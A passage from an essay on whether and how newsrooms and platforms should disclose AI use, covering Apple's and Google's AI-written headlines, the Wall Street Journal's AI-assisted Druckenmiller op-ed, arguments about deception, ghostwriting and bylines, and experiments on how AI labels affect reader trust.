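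Future, the British company that publishes PC Gamer and Tom's Guide, lists "Ideation – for headlines and interview questions" among the permitted uses in its guidance, which also covers freelancers. "Ideation" implies that the journalist still does the writing, but an idea for a headline, unlike an idea for an article, is often already the finished text. "Suggest", the word that CityBeat, AP and the Labor Press all use, has the same problem. An editor who accepts the first suggestion complies with all four policies as fully as one who rewrites it.

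Readers can learn about the practice from these policy pages, but neither AP nor the Labor Press promises to mark individual headlines. Newsweek went a little further by putting a box on its articles with a link to its AI rules (Nieman Lab, 2024). People who saw only the headline, on the home page or in a search result, would not have seen the box.

The policies that require an editor's approval rule out publishing a headline that no editor has read. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) does allow some unreviewed AI content, such as a chatbot's replies. It calls for safeguards, training on verified material and regular monitoring. A newsroom could apply that clause to software that writes thousands of search headlines a month. Monitoring would show whether the software was reliable overall, but an editor might not discover a false headline until thousands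 of people had read it.

### Apple's notification summaries

In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that used AI to summarize groups of notifications on its newer phones. It could replace three alerts from the BBC's app with one line, still under the BBC's name. That December a summary of BBC alerts included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had never reported that he had. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so the notification did not look obviously wrong.

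A ProPublica journalist posted a screenshot of another false summary, "Netanyahu arrested", under the name of the New York Times, though the BBC could not verify the image. *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) also lists a summary attributed to the BBC that named the winner of a darts final before it was played, and one attributed to the Washington Post that reported the firing of Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. The BBC complained that its audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name and that includes notifications". Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called for a ban on the feature, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple faces criticism after shockingly bad Apple Intelligence headline errors*. Apple switched off the feature for news in January 2025.

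The software developer Simon Willison concluded from the BBC's complaint that it is irresponsible to have a language model summarise headlines without human review (Willison, 2024). Apple had no practical way to provide that review. As Willison understood it, the phone itself produced each summary from the notifications its owner had received, so no editor could have read it before the owner did.

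Apple had disclosed the use of AI with a small icon on the summaries, which users had to recognise and connect with the possibility of error. It disclosed much more when it brought the feature back for news in 2025 with iOS 26. The summaries are in italics and marked with a symbol, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*. Users who switch the feature on for news apps see a red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information". AppleInsider notes that news is the only category of app with such a warning. The notifications also have a footer, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to 9to5Mac.

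The footer is the most useful of these because it appears every time and names the company responsible. The red warning appears when someone turns the feature on, possibly months before they read a false summary. Its advice is also hard to follow, because a reader can verify a summary only by opening the original alert or the article, which the summary was meant to save them from doing.

### Google's replacement headlines

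In late 2025 Google began testing AI-written headlines, most about four words long, in Discover, a feed of articles on many Android phones and in Google's app. The technology site Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect Valve's new Steam Machine, a gaming computer, to be as cheap as a games console. Discover gave the article the headline "Steam Machine price revealed", although the article revealed no price. The Decoder pointed out that Google's own rules for Discover forbid clickbait. Another headline, "BG3 players exploit children", appeared on a PC Gamer article about the video game Baldur's Gate 3. The magazine responded with *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours*, in which the writer asked readers not to blame him.

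Readers had little chance of telling that AI had written a headline. MobileSyrup (2025) reported that Discover showed its AI label, "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", only to people who tapped "See more", and that the label did not specify whether AI had written the headline, the summary or both.

Google described the trial as a "small UI experiment" at the time, according to Android Authority. In January 2026 it made AI headlines a standard feature because they "perform well" with users, 9to5Google reports. Google says it doesn't replace any publisher's headline, but writes titles for "trending topics", meaning stories that several outlets have covered. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) accepts the distinction but explains why readers are unlikely to notice it. A trending topic looks almost the same as an ordinary article in the feed, except that it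 has a line such as "Android Authority +11" in place of one outlet's name and no "Follow" button. The large picture comes from the first outlet named, and tapping it opens that outlet's article.

The defence is even weaker if only one outlet is involved. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) reports that the titles often link to just one story. One of them, "US reverses foreign drone ban", promoted a PCMag article that reported the opposite.

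Google has also tried this in its main search results. A headline in The Verge teased Microsoft about how it was rebranding Copilot, its AI assistant, and Google replaced it with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told the Columbia Journalism Review that it had generated titles automatically for many years, that this was a small experiment using text from the article, and that it did not plan to roll it out. Google is right that automatic titles are not new, and nobody expects a notice when a search engine cuts off a long title. But using a language model to write a new headline is different, and in this case Google, not The Verge, made the jab at marketing teams.

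By October 2026, Google was telling website owners to check AI-generated content, including titles, by hand before publishing it (Southern, 2026, *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*). The headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" would have failed that check.

### Who owed the reader the disclosure

Apple and Google were responsible for disclosing the use of AI because they chose to have it write the headlines, they designed the screens where people read them, and only they knew which words a given reader would see. The BBC couldn't label a summary that it hadn't written and that existed only on someone's phone.

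Readers need to know that the publisher didn't write the headline, not only that AI was involved. If Discover had printed just "AI-generated headline" beside the drone story, many people would have concluded that PCMag uses AI to write its headlines and doesn't check them, which might have hurt PCMag more than no label. Apple's current footer avoids this by naming Apple, but the wording MobileSyrup found in Discover didn't name anyone.

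Publishers have gained some control since then. Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let them opt out of AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, without losing their ranking (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). In October, *Should Publishers Block Google's AI From Using Their Content?* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) described a new control that also covers AI-powered Discover. One might argue that a publisher who does not opt out now shares responsibility for what Google writes.

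The NW Labor Press doesn't block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, because it cares more about readers getting news of the labour movement than about getting credit for it. McIntosh explains this on the policy page and says that the paper loses visits as a result. Even with that much disclosure, readers can't know whether a particular headline on their phone is the paper's or Google's unless the company displaying it tells them.

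Google is replacing more than headlines. *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Google had begun replacing some links to publishers in Discover with AI summaries of about two sentences. One summary covered 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert, and the search specialist who noticed it could open only one of the stories. *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in September Google was testing a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview instead of the article. People who stop at the AI text have even less chance of discovering that the publisher put it differently.

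### One story, three headlines

Suppose the council voted 5–4 to close the Elm Street library next June unless residents raise $200,000 by March. A reporter writes a 900-word story about the vote without AI, and an editor checks it.

An editor asks a chatbot for headlines. Two of the suggestions are "Council votes 5–4 to close Elm Street library" and "Residents have until March to save Elm Street library". Both are true, though the first makes the matter sound settled and the second sounds like an appeal. The editor chooses the second, confirms the deadline in the minutes and publishes the headline unchanged.

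Now suppose that the newspaper lets software write its search headlines and nobody at the paper reads them. People who search for the library see "Elm Street library closes after 5–4 vote". The library is still open and will be until at least June. Some of them will stop going, and some who might have given money will assume it is too late.

Finally, a phone's news feed combines the article with reports from a television station and a local blog. Its AI writes the headline "City shuts its libraries" and places it above the newspaper's name and photograph. The city's four other libraries are staying open.

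The table applies each of the threshold tests to the three headlines. "Yes" means that somebody should tell the reader.

| Headline | AI played any part | AI composed the words | AI changed the substance | Readers would be surprised | Nobody checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Residents have until March to save Elm Street library", chosen by an editor | Yes | Yes for the headline, no for the article | Arguable | Probably not | No |
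| "Elm Street library closes after 5–4 vote", published unread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| "City shuts its libraries", written by a platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests disagree only about the headline that the editor chose. Navaroli would disclose it, as she would any use of AI. The composition test would label the headline but not the article. Fletcher and Nielsen's survey suggests that few readers would be surprised by the use of AI here. The substance test is harder to apply. If the editor had meant to lead with the vote and changed course after seeing the suggestion, AI influenced what people in the city took from the story, even though every fact was the reporter's. But the editor could have got the same idea from a colleague, and no newspaper would have disclosed that. A sentence on the policy page seems enough here.

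The case is less clear if the editor approves both headlines and lets software pick the one that gets more clicks. A person has checked every word, so the review test still doesn't require disclosure. But nobody at the newspaper has decided whether to present the closure as settled or as something residents can prevent, and Schell would count that choice as an editorial decision.

Under every test, the unread headline requires disclosure, even though an editor read the whole article. A newsroom that says a person reviews its stories therefore has to make sure a person reviews the headlines too. Adding a label could satisfy the tests, but it would leave people who stopped visiting the library no better informed. An editor who knows the story could catch the error in a few seconds, so there seems to be little reason to choose a label over a check.

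The newspaper can do neither for "City shuts its libraries". It may not learn of the headline until someone calls to complain. The company that runs the feed would have to put its own name on the headline in the feed, where people will read it before deciding whether to open the article.

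## Does undisclosed AI use mislead the reader?

Headlines don't carry bylines, so a machine-written headline can't mislead readers about who wrote it. Most articles do, and people often read an opinion piece because of who wrote it. If a chatbot wrote the text and the newspaper doesn't say so, it may have deceived its readers, or it may only have left out a production detail. Critics usually allege deception. Some also argue that readers have a right to know about AI use even when it deceives no one.

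### The Druckenmiller op-ed

On 24 August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak", in which Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the US Treasury for buying long-term government bonds to hold down their yields. The article made news partly because Druckenmiller had mentored the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Readers soon noticed phrases that sounded like a chatbot, such as "There is a quieter cost, too", and the economist Claudia Sahm posted the article's score of 100% AI from the detector Pangram.

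A reporter asked Druckenmiller about his use of AI the next day. According to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, he replied that of course he had used it, that he wasn't embarrassed, and that he didn't know why the question was relevant. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message."

Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's editorial page, stood by Druckenmiller. He said the paper cares whether a contributor's argument is original and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. In a column that Roush (2026) excerpts in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, Gigot wrote that his own staff may not use AI to draft anything, because "Our readers need to know we're not subcontracting our ideas or prose". He treats contributors differently because they aren't professional writers and many already employ speechwriters.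 He suspected that Druckenmiller's staff had helped with his earlier op-eds, and said that although Druckenmiller had used AI this time, the ideas were his in each case.

The Wall Street Journal published the op-ed without an AI disclosure and did not add one after the admission of AI use, Nover (2026) reported in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. The paper's newsroom follows separate standards and promises that a journalist reviews any work with AI inputs. LoGiurato (2026) reported in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some newsroom staff and the paper's union worried about the precedent.

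Earlier the same month, the Financial Times had handled a similar case differently. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, had used AI to condense a longer draft of a column about tariffs. The FT put a note at the top that told readers what he had done and that its code prohibits AI in the writing process, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). The other column, which AI had largely written if Pangram was right, carried no such notice.

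The opinion editors who answered Nieman Lab's survey of 24 newspapers were closer to the FT. The Los Angeles Times lets contributors use AI for research but not to generate text, Abu-Fadel reports, and USA Today allows only basic spelling and grammar checks. Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans. Period." A reader who knows that the Tribune forbids AI writing will assume that a person wrote an unmarked op-ed there, even though a ban is not a disclosure rule.

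### Deceiving and withholding

The charge of deception against the Journal can be set out in steps:

1. A byline leads readers to believe that the person named wrote the piece.
2. A chatbot wrote it, so their belief is false.
3. The author or the newspaper knows this and could correct it with one line of text.
4. Anyone who causes a false belief and knowingly leaves it uncorrected has deceived the people who hold it.
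5. Newspapers shouldn't deceive their readers, so they should disclose the AI.

Few people would dispute that newspapers shouldn't deceive their readers. It is less clear what a byline leads readers to believe and whether saying nothing can count as deception.

Philosophers usually define deceiving someone as intentionally getting them to believe something false. Keeping quiet doesn't normally qualify. If a woman never mentions her salary, her neighbours don't know what she earns, but she hasn't given them a wrong figure. But people can deceive without saying anything false. Immanuel Kant, in his lectures on ethics, described a man who packs his luggage so that onlookers will conclude he is going on a journey. Kant didn't think this was a lie, since the man had declared nothing, but the man has still tried to mislead them.

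Silence can deceive too, if the other person has good reason to expect you to speak up. Thomas Carson, in *Lying and Deception* (2010), gives the example of a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money and doesn't mention it. The client concludes that no such exemption exists, because he pays her to tell him about them. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), likewise allow for deception by omission, in which one person intentionally lets another go on believing something false.

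Many undisclosed uses of AI are more like the salary than the tax exemption. If the reporter on the library story used AI to find the right page of the minutes, readers aren't misled, because they have no belief about how the reporter found it. An op-ed is harder to classify, because a byline is already a statement about who wrote it.

Critics and defenders of the Journal disagree about what readers take that statement to mean. Elizabeth Spiers, a contributing opinion writer at the New York Times, argues in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that readers assume op-ed writers do their own writing. Tofel, whose ground rules are stricter for other kinds of writing, thinks readers know roughly how op-eds by chief executives and public officials come about. Neither offers evidence, and both may be right about different readers. Axios found people on the finance side of X praising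 Druckenmiller, and Sahm called his use of AI "the sickest burn of 2026" because Druckenmiller hadn't even wasted his own time on Bessent. The technology investor Jason Calacanis, by contrast, thought it "unforgivable" that the piece had no clear disclosure in its first sentence.

Readers who assume that billionaires have help may still misjudge how much effort a piece took. In *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point*, Pete Pachal, who runs the AI and media site The Media Copilot, points out that nobody argued that the piece was wrong: "They argued it was cheap." A polished column used to be decent evidence that somebody, perhaps an employee, had spent hours on the question, and now a chatbot can produce one in a minute. That change explains much of the anger, but it is a weak reason to require disclosure. Columnists have always written some pieces quickly without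 telling anyone, and Druckenmiller says he vetted every word and rejected many of the AI's suggestions, which takes time.

It is also hard to say who deceived the reader. Druckenmiller admitted using AI as soon as someone asked, so he doesn't seem to have been hiding it. Susie Banikarim, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* (2026), doesn't fault him, since he probably assumed that an editor would have objected if it were a problem. If the editors didn't know on Monday, they weren't deceiving anyone then either. By Tuesday they did know and left the article unchanged, which looks like deception by omission, though Gigot was discussing the AI use openly in his own pages. But a reader who finds the op-ed through a search and never saw the column has only the byline to go on.

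Gigot's rule for his staff is a problem for his defence. He bans AI drafting because readers need to know that both the ideas and the prose are the writer's own. If readers care about that in staff columns, some presumably care in guest columns too, and they can't tell from a guest's byline that a different rule applies. The Journal could fix this without asking guests whether they used AI, by adding a line under their columns saying that contributors may have had help with the writing, including from AI.

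### O'Neill on secrecy and trust

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued against treating openness as the cure for distrust. Institutions had become far more transparent without, as far as she could see, becoming more trusted. She argued that trust is destroyed by deception rather than secrecy. Close relatives often trust one another completely without disclosing their finances, while an organisation can publish a huge amount of information and still deceive people. She concluded that anyone who wants to restore trust should try to reduce deception and lies, not secrecy.

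O'Neill's argument counts against Navaroli's kind of transparency in newsrooms. A newspaper that doesn't list its transcription software is keeping the kind of secret relatives keep, and readers who find out have no reason to feel cheated. They would be right to stop trusting a newspaper that denied using AI while using it. O'Neill's argument also applies to disclosures themselves, because a vague or flattering label can mislead.

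It doesn't settle the Druckenmiller case, though, because there the secret and the possible deception are the same thing. Whether the silence deceived anyone still depends on what readers believed about the byline. O'Neill also wanted people to be able to judge what others tell them, and suggested that journalists and editors declare their financial interests, so she wasn't arguing that institutions may keep quiet whenever it suits them. An undeclared interest can matter even to readers who never thought to ask about it and so have no false belief, and the same might be true of AI use.

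### The right to choose

Dhawan (2026), a leadership writer, argues in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire* that people should have "full awareness" of whether and how AI helped make something when they choose whether to engage with it. On this view, readers decide how to spend their time and money, some would decide differently if they knew about the AI, and the publisher can easily tell them. The argument doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief, since a reader who never wondered who wrote an op-ed has still lost the chance to skip it.

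Almost any fact about an article or its author would lead some reader to choose differently. One reader might avoid columnists who dictate and another might avoid columnists who went to Harvard, but newspapers don't have to tell either of them. The argument therefore needs a limit, such as counting only facts that many readers care about and that bear on why they are reading. Machine authorship of an opinion piece probably meets that test. Mahadevan opposes a duty to disclose every use. He thinks the Journal should have disclosed this one because audiences want to know if they are reading human writing or something "straight out of a chatbot", but he wouldn't say the same about autocomplete.

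Dhawan wants much more than a yes-or-no label. She would have every op-ed, novel and college essay include a bibliography, which she calls "proof of sweat", stating where the ideas came from, what AI did and what thinking the human did. She cites as a precedent Steam, the largest platform for PC games, which makes developers declare AI content and distinguish material generated in advance from material generated during play. She admits that developers can avoid full disclosure by giving vague answers. According to a paraphrase of his column in the Greek newspaper To Vima, Gigot doubts that disclosure would work in practice and asks if editors would have to interrogate every contributor about exactly how they used a chatbot. That is a fair objection to proof of sweat, but a much weaker one to a single question on the submission form, which editors could ask even though they would have to trust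 the answer.

Joe Weisenthal, who co-hosts a Bloomberg podcast, thinks that in the long run all that matters is whether the writing is any good. That makes sense as a guide to his own reading, and he can reasonably ignore a label disclosing AI use. But it doesn't justify the Journal keeping that information from Calacanis, who would rather not read the piece at all.

### The source of likely errors

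Disclosure could also protect readers from mistakes. If AI text contains more invented facts than human text, a reader who knows that AI wrote something can be more careful with it.

There is some evidence that AI-generated news contains more false claims. The audit *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found that articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain hallucinated claims, meaning ones the software made up. But AI-generated articles appear more often in smaller local outlets, which may have fewer people to check them, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

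It is less clear what readers could do with the warning. Dhawan mentions Steven Rosenbaum, whose non-fiction book about AI contained fabricated quotes from real people, and Alex Preston, whose New York Times book review closely resembled another review of the same book because of passages an AI tool had added. Readers couldn't have identified Rosenbaum's fake quotes from a "Written with AI" label on the cover, and readers of Preston's review would still have had to find the other review and compare them. Editors and authors can check for these problems far more easily than readers can, and can do so before publication. The warning is most useful where nobody has checked the text, as with a chatbot's replies, because then only the reader can check it.

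The argument that undisclosed AI use misleads the reader gives very little reason to label the Druckenmiller op-ed. The complaints were about style and effort, and Druckenmiller says he vetted the text.

### Whose work readers support

Some readers care about who gets paid. In May 2025, Business Insider laid off about a fifth of its staff, and its chief executive announced plans to go "all-in on AI". It began publishing AI-generated stories that December. TheWrap reports that an employee said at a union rally the same month that people felt "very threatened". A subscriber who pays to keep reporters employed would want to know which stories reporters wrote, even if the AI-generated ones are accurate.

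This is a familiar kind of consumer concern. Paying growers a fair price doesn't change how coffee tastes, but people still buy fair-trade coffee. The legal scholar Douglas Kysar argued in *Preferences for Processes* (2004) that regulators shouldn't dismiss concerns about how something was made merely because the finished product is no different. Navaroli's objection to AI, which includes what the companies took from writers to build it, is of this kind.

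But fair trade works without requiring other coffee companies to admit that their coffee isn't fair trade. Growers who meet the standard advertise it. *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse* (Pachal, 2026) collects examples of media companies that have started doing the equivalent. The radio company iHeartMedia promises that its output is "Guaranteed Human", the credits of the Apple TV series *Pluribus* state that humans made the show, and The Tyee, an independent Canadian news outlet, has a flat no-AI policy for its journalism. If enough outlets did this, readers who care about labour could find what they want without other outlets having to disclose their AI use.

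The weakness is that readers have to believe the promise, because nobody checks on columnists the way inspectors check on farms that grow certified coffee. The New York Times forbids its opinion contributors to use generative AI. In November 2026 readers ran an essay there by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert through Pangram, which estimated that more than 70% of it was AI-generated. In *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026), Alpert says he didn't use AI to write it, and a detector's score can't prove that he did.

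In Druckenmiller's case, AI probably replaced an employee or a hired writer whom the Journal would not have named either. Readers who want to know whose labour they are supporting should have objected to uncredited human writing too, long before AI.

### Ghostwriting

Staff or public-relations firms write many of the op-eds that politicians and executives sign, and newspapers don't tell readers. Defenders of the Journal ask why using AI should be any different. Gigot's version of the argument was "This time he used AI", and Weisenthal pointed out that important people had long signed op-eds "entirely written by some underling" without much controversy.

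Someone who accepts the comparison between ghostwriting and AI use could conclude that newspapers should disclose both or that they need not disclose either. Tofel takes the second view for op-eds, although he would have ghostwriters named in other kinds of writing. He thinks readers understand the convention, so he finds disclosure "less compelling", including disclosure of AI. Instead, he says editors must know who or what did the writing and make sure that the person signing stands behind every word.

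Dan Kennedy, who writes the blog Media Nation, leans the opposite way. In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, he would require disclosure when either a ghostwriter or a chatbot writes a chief executive's op-ed. He argues that this would be fair to readers and would make the piece less persuasive, which he thinks is right if the author couldn't be bothered to write it. He exempts speeches because the speaker at least has to stand up and deliver them. Kennedy also recalls Joe Biden's first presidential campaign, in the 1988 race. Nobody minded that Biden used words from his paid speechwriters, but using words from the British politician Neil Kinnock drove him out of the race. Both practices involved someone else's words, but people had accepted only the use of speechwriters.

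Tofel's exemption depends on that sort of acceptance, so it covers fewer people than it seems to. Readers may well assume that a senator has a speechwriter, but they don't assume it about a retired teacher who writes 700 words against closing the Elm Street library. The exemption therefore doesn't apply to her if a chatbot wrote her piece. People with staff could use AI without disclosing it while everyone else would have to disclose, which is close to the double standard that Dhawan complains about. Helen Jung of the Oregonian told Nieman Lab that newspapers already publish op-eds written by communications staff, so it would be hard to justify banning ordinary contributors from polishing their own prose with AI. She still won't accept AI-generated drafts or arguments. Jung's point is a good reason to let the teacher use a chatbot for polishing, but it has no bearing on whether to tell readers.

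Others reject the comparison with human ghostwriters. Spiers argues that constructing an argument and putting it into words are the same activity, so someone who hands over the writing hands over much of the thinking. A human ghostwriter has to ask what the client thinks and can notice when he hasn't decided. A chatbot given a two-line request will supply the missing reasons itself. If they sound sensible, the client may adopt them and later remember them as his own.

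That last possibility matters because Gigot's defence depends on the ideas being Druckenmiller's. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, warns that writers who use AI may sincerely insist that their ideas are their own without being able to tell whether they are. An experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), suggests how this could happen. They had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions shifted both the opinions in their posts and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

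Druckenmiller is unlikely to have been affected this way. The participants were writing about a question that many of them had probably not thought through, whereas he has traded bonds for decades, and Spiers herself describes his argument as the long-held consensus on Wall Street. So the comparison with ghostwriting fits him quite well. It works much less well for a contributor who starts with a vague feeling about libraries and asks a chatbot for an op-ed. To tell which kind of contributor they are dealing with, an editor has to ask more than whether the person used AI, and could start by asking them to explain the argument.

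The ghostwriting objection succeeds against anyone who wants AI op-eds labeled but accepts undisclosed human ghostwriting, at least if the complaint is deception. It doesn't show that newspapers were right to hide the ghostwriters. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) grants that AI is replacing one form of slop with another in op-eds, but still concludes that the Journal should disclose substantive AI use.

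### "I stand by all these words"

Pachal answers the charge of deception differently, arguing that critics misunderstand bylines. In Fast Company Middle East's *The robot byline is quietly disappearing*, he writes that the person named at the top never wrote every word, since editors, wire services, headline writers and spellcheckers all contributed. A byline therefore means "I stand by all these words", not "I wrote all these words". On this view, readers need the name of somebody who will answer for the article, which an AI label can't provide.

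Druckenmiller passes this test easily, because he put his name to the piece, vetted it, and defended it when a reporter called. "Margaux Blanchard", the byline on the essays that Business Insider took down, fails it, because the site couldn't verify that anyone was behind the name. This view also makes it unnecessary to work out how much of a text AI wrote. The reporter on the library story who accepted a hundred small suggestions doesn't have to decide which one made the article AI-generated, and only has to be willing to defend the whole article.

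This is a good account of what editors want a byline to do, but readers might understand bylines differently, and whether an article misleads them depends on what they take the name to mean. A writer can also stand by an article without having checked it. A reporter at Dagbladet who produces three quotation stories in an evening, for example, stands by all of them. Reporters can also lose their jobs for getting things wrong, which gives their bylines some force, but Druckenmiller has no job at the Journal to lose and, as Dhawan notes, no fans to please.

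An author who takes responsibility for machine-written text also does nothing for readers who object to it for other reasons. If someone wants to read or pay for human writing, a named person's approval of machine-written text doesn't give them that.

Pachal still wants disclosure, but in proportion to how much the AI contributed. He thinks routine editing needs no notice, substantial drafting needs a specific note, and largely automated reporting needs an explanation of both the system and the human review. If Pangram was even roughly right about "Let the Bond Market Speak", the piece needed a note by Pachal's standards as well as Kennedy's.

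### When the byline names a machine

An AI byline such as "Business Insider AI News Desk" makes clear that software wrote the story, but readers can't tell from it whom to blame for a mistake. Pachal thinks this is the main fault of AI bylines. He argues that there is little incentive to make the words good unless somebody prominently stands behind them. Jamie Heller, Business Insider's editor-in-chief, chose quick items for the byline, such as obituaries of chief executives, where she thought more reporting wouldn't "add a ton of value". Editors oversaw these stories, but their names weren't in the byline.

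Business Insider has since ended the experiment, and Fortune has ended one of its own. AI writing continues, but without the AI bylines. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune, used AI to produce more than 600 stories in six months. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, still marks articles with "AI Boost", and ESPN still credits its writing software, but Pachal sees fewer AI bylines than he used to.

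Some of the reasons for preferring a human byline have little to do with responsibility. AI bylines attract critics, and readers may trust the article less. Google's guidance stresses clear human authorship, and the company has said that an AI byline is probably not the best way to disclose AI. On Pachal's own site, articles under human names rank higher in Google's results than those under its AI byline. So a publisher gains visits by replacing an AI byline with a person's, even if nothing else about the article changes. In that case the byline would be there to improve search ranking, and it would hardly be a promise to readers. At the Sacramento Bee, reporters objected to having their bylines on content that AI had mostly written. They were right to object, because a promise to stand by an article isn't worth much if an employer makes it on the reporter's behalf.

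The Cleveland Plain Dealer has tried to tell readers about both the reporter and the AI behind a story. Chris Quinn hired an "AI rewrite specialist", who uses a chatbot to turn reporters' material into drafts and checks the facts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). In a column quoted by Convulsions' *AI Didn't Write This*, Quinn says that editors then review the story and the reporter signs off on the final version. The paper paired the reporter's name with "Advance Local Express Desk" on articles about subjects including an ice-carving festival and a pack of dogs that killed chickens. A note at the end said that the article "was produced with assistance from AI tools" and that staff had reviewed it, according to SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn’t Human*.

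On Pachal's view, the byline serves its purpose, because the reporter who gathered the facts is the right person to answer for them. But in the disclosure, "Express Desk" sounds like a team of people who write quickly, and most people would take "assistance from AI tools" to mean help with spelling or research, when the AI wrote the draft. A note meant to be transparent could therefore give readers who reach the end a false belief they didn't have before. O'Neill's warning applies better here than to anything in the Druckenmiller affair. "AI wrote this article from our reporter's notes, and an editor checked it" would take up no more space. Pachal reports that the paper now generally leaves the AI byline off unless the human contribution is extremely small.

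Pachal's site has a clearer arrangement. Its article on the Nieman Lab survey, in which opinion editors turned down AI-written op-eds, lists "The Copilot" as author and Romy Abu-Fadel as editor, with a note that AI drafts such posts and people then edit them. Readers can tell what wrote the article and which person to complain to. Judging by Pachal's experience, though, they are less likely to find it on Google.

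## How AI labels change what readers believe

Publishers are giving up AI bylines partly because they fear readers will trust the work less. Experiments suggest they are right, although the loss of trust in news is usually small. Yet most readers say they want to be told when AI has been used.

### What readers ask for

In a Trusting News survey, 94% of American news consumers wanted openness about AI. About 94% thought it important to know how journalists would keep their work accurate and ethical, and 87% wanted to know why the newsroom had used AI, according to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. The survey also found that 92% thought it very important to know whether a person had reviewed the content before publication.

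Survey respondents can easily agree that newsrooms should be open, so a question that offers an alternative is more informative. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon asked such a question of 1,483 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents could say that news organisations should "alert readers or viewers that AI was used", or that they didn't need to know "as long as they stand by their reporting". The second option is close to Pachal's theory of the byline, which holds that readers mainly need somebody to answer for the article. Only 15% of people who had just read an article without an AI label chose that option, and only 11% of those who had seen a label. More than 80% of each group wanted the alert. Of the people who wanted disclosure, 78% asked for a note explaining how the newsroom had used AI, and half favoured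 a byline crediting AI.

The sample was younger, better educated and more liberal than the American public, but the answers are too lopsided for that to matter much.

Readers also want to hear about fairly small uses. Trusting News asked the readers of ten newsrooms which uses of AI it was "extremely important" to disclose. A majority chose each use except translation, which 43% chose. AP chose translations as the use to label, but these readers seem to care least about them of the uses listed. Asked about AI in general, more than 60% said news organisations should use it only with clear ethical guidelines, and 30% said they should never use it.

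### How far belief falls

Researchers measure the effect of an AI label by showing people the same text with and without it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, did this with 1,976 Americans in August and September 2023. Each person saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half of them true and half taken from fact-checking sites that had rated them false. Each headline came in two versions, the original and one that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote from the full article. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on some or all of the AI headlines. One group also saw the label on headlines written by people, which let the researchers separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Half the participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 ("certainly false") to 6 ("certainly true"), and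 the other half rated how likely they were to share it.

Labelling an AI-written headline as AI lowered its accuracy rating by 0.21 points. Willingness to share also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Wrongly labelling a human-written headline as AI still lowered its rating by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison, so people were reacting to the label rather than the writing. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the journalists' own, and the label removed almost all of that advantage.

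The label also didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, because it lowered their belief in both by about the same amount. But participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Labeling a false headline as false lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the AI label did.

Toff and Simon used whole articles, generated by a company called HeyWire AI, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries and the criminal investigation of President Biden's son Hunter. Participants read one of them under the name of an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press", with or without a label disclosing the use of AI. Those who saw no label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who saw one rated it at 5.5. Ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness barely differed between the two groups.

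*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a panel recruited from randomly chosen British addresses, because people who sign up for paid surveys may not react as the general public does. In mid-2024, 3,861 panel members saw an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made readers slightly less interested in learning more about the policy, but no less likely to support it.

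The four experiments used different scales, so the last column of the table gives each fall as a share of the scale's full range.

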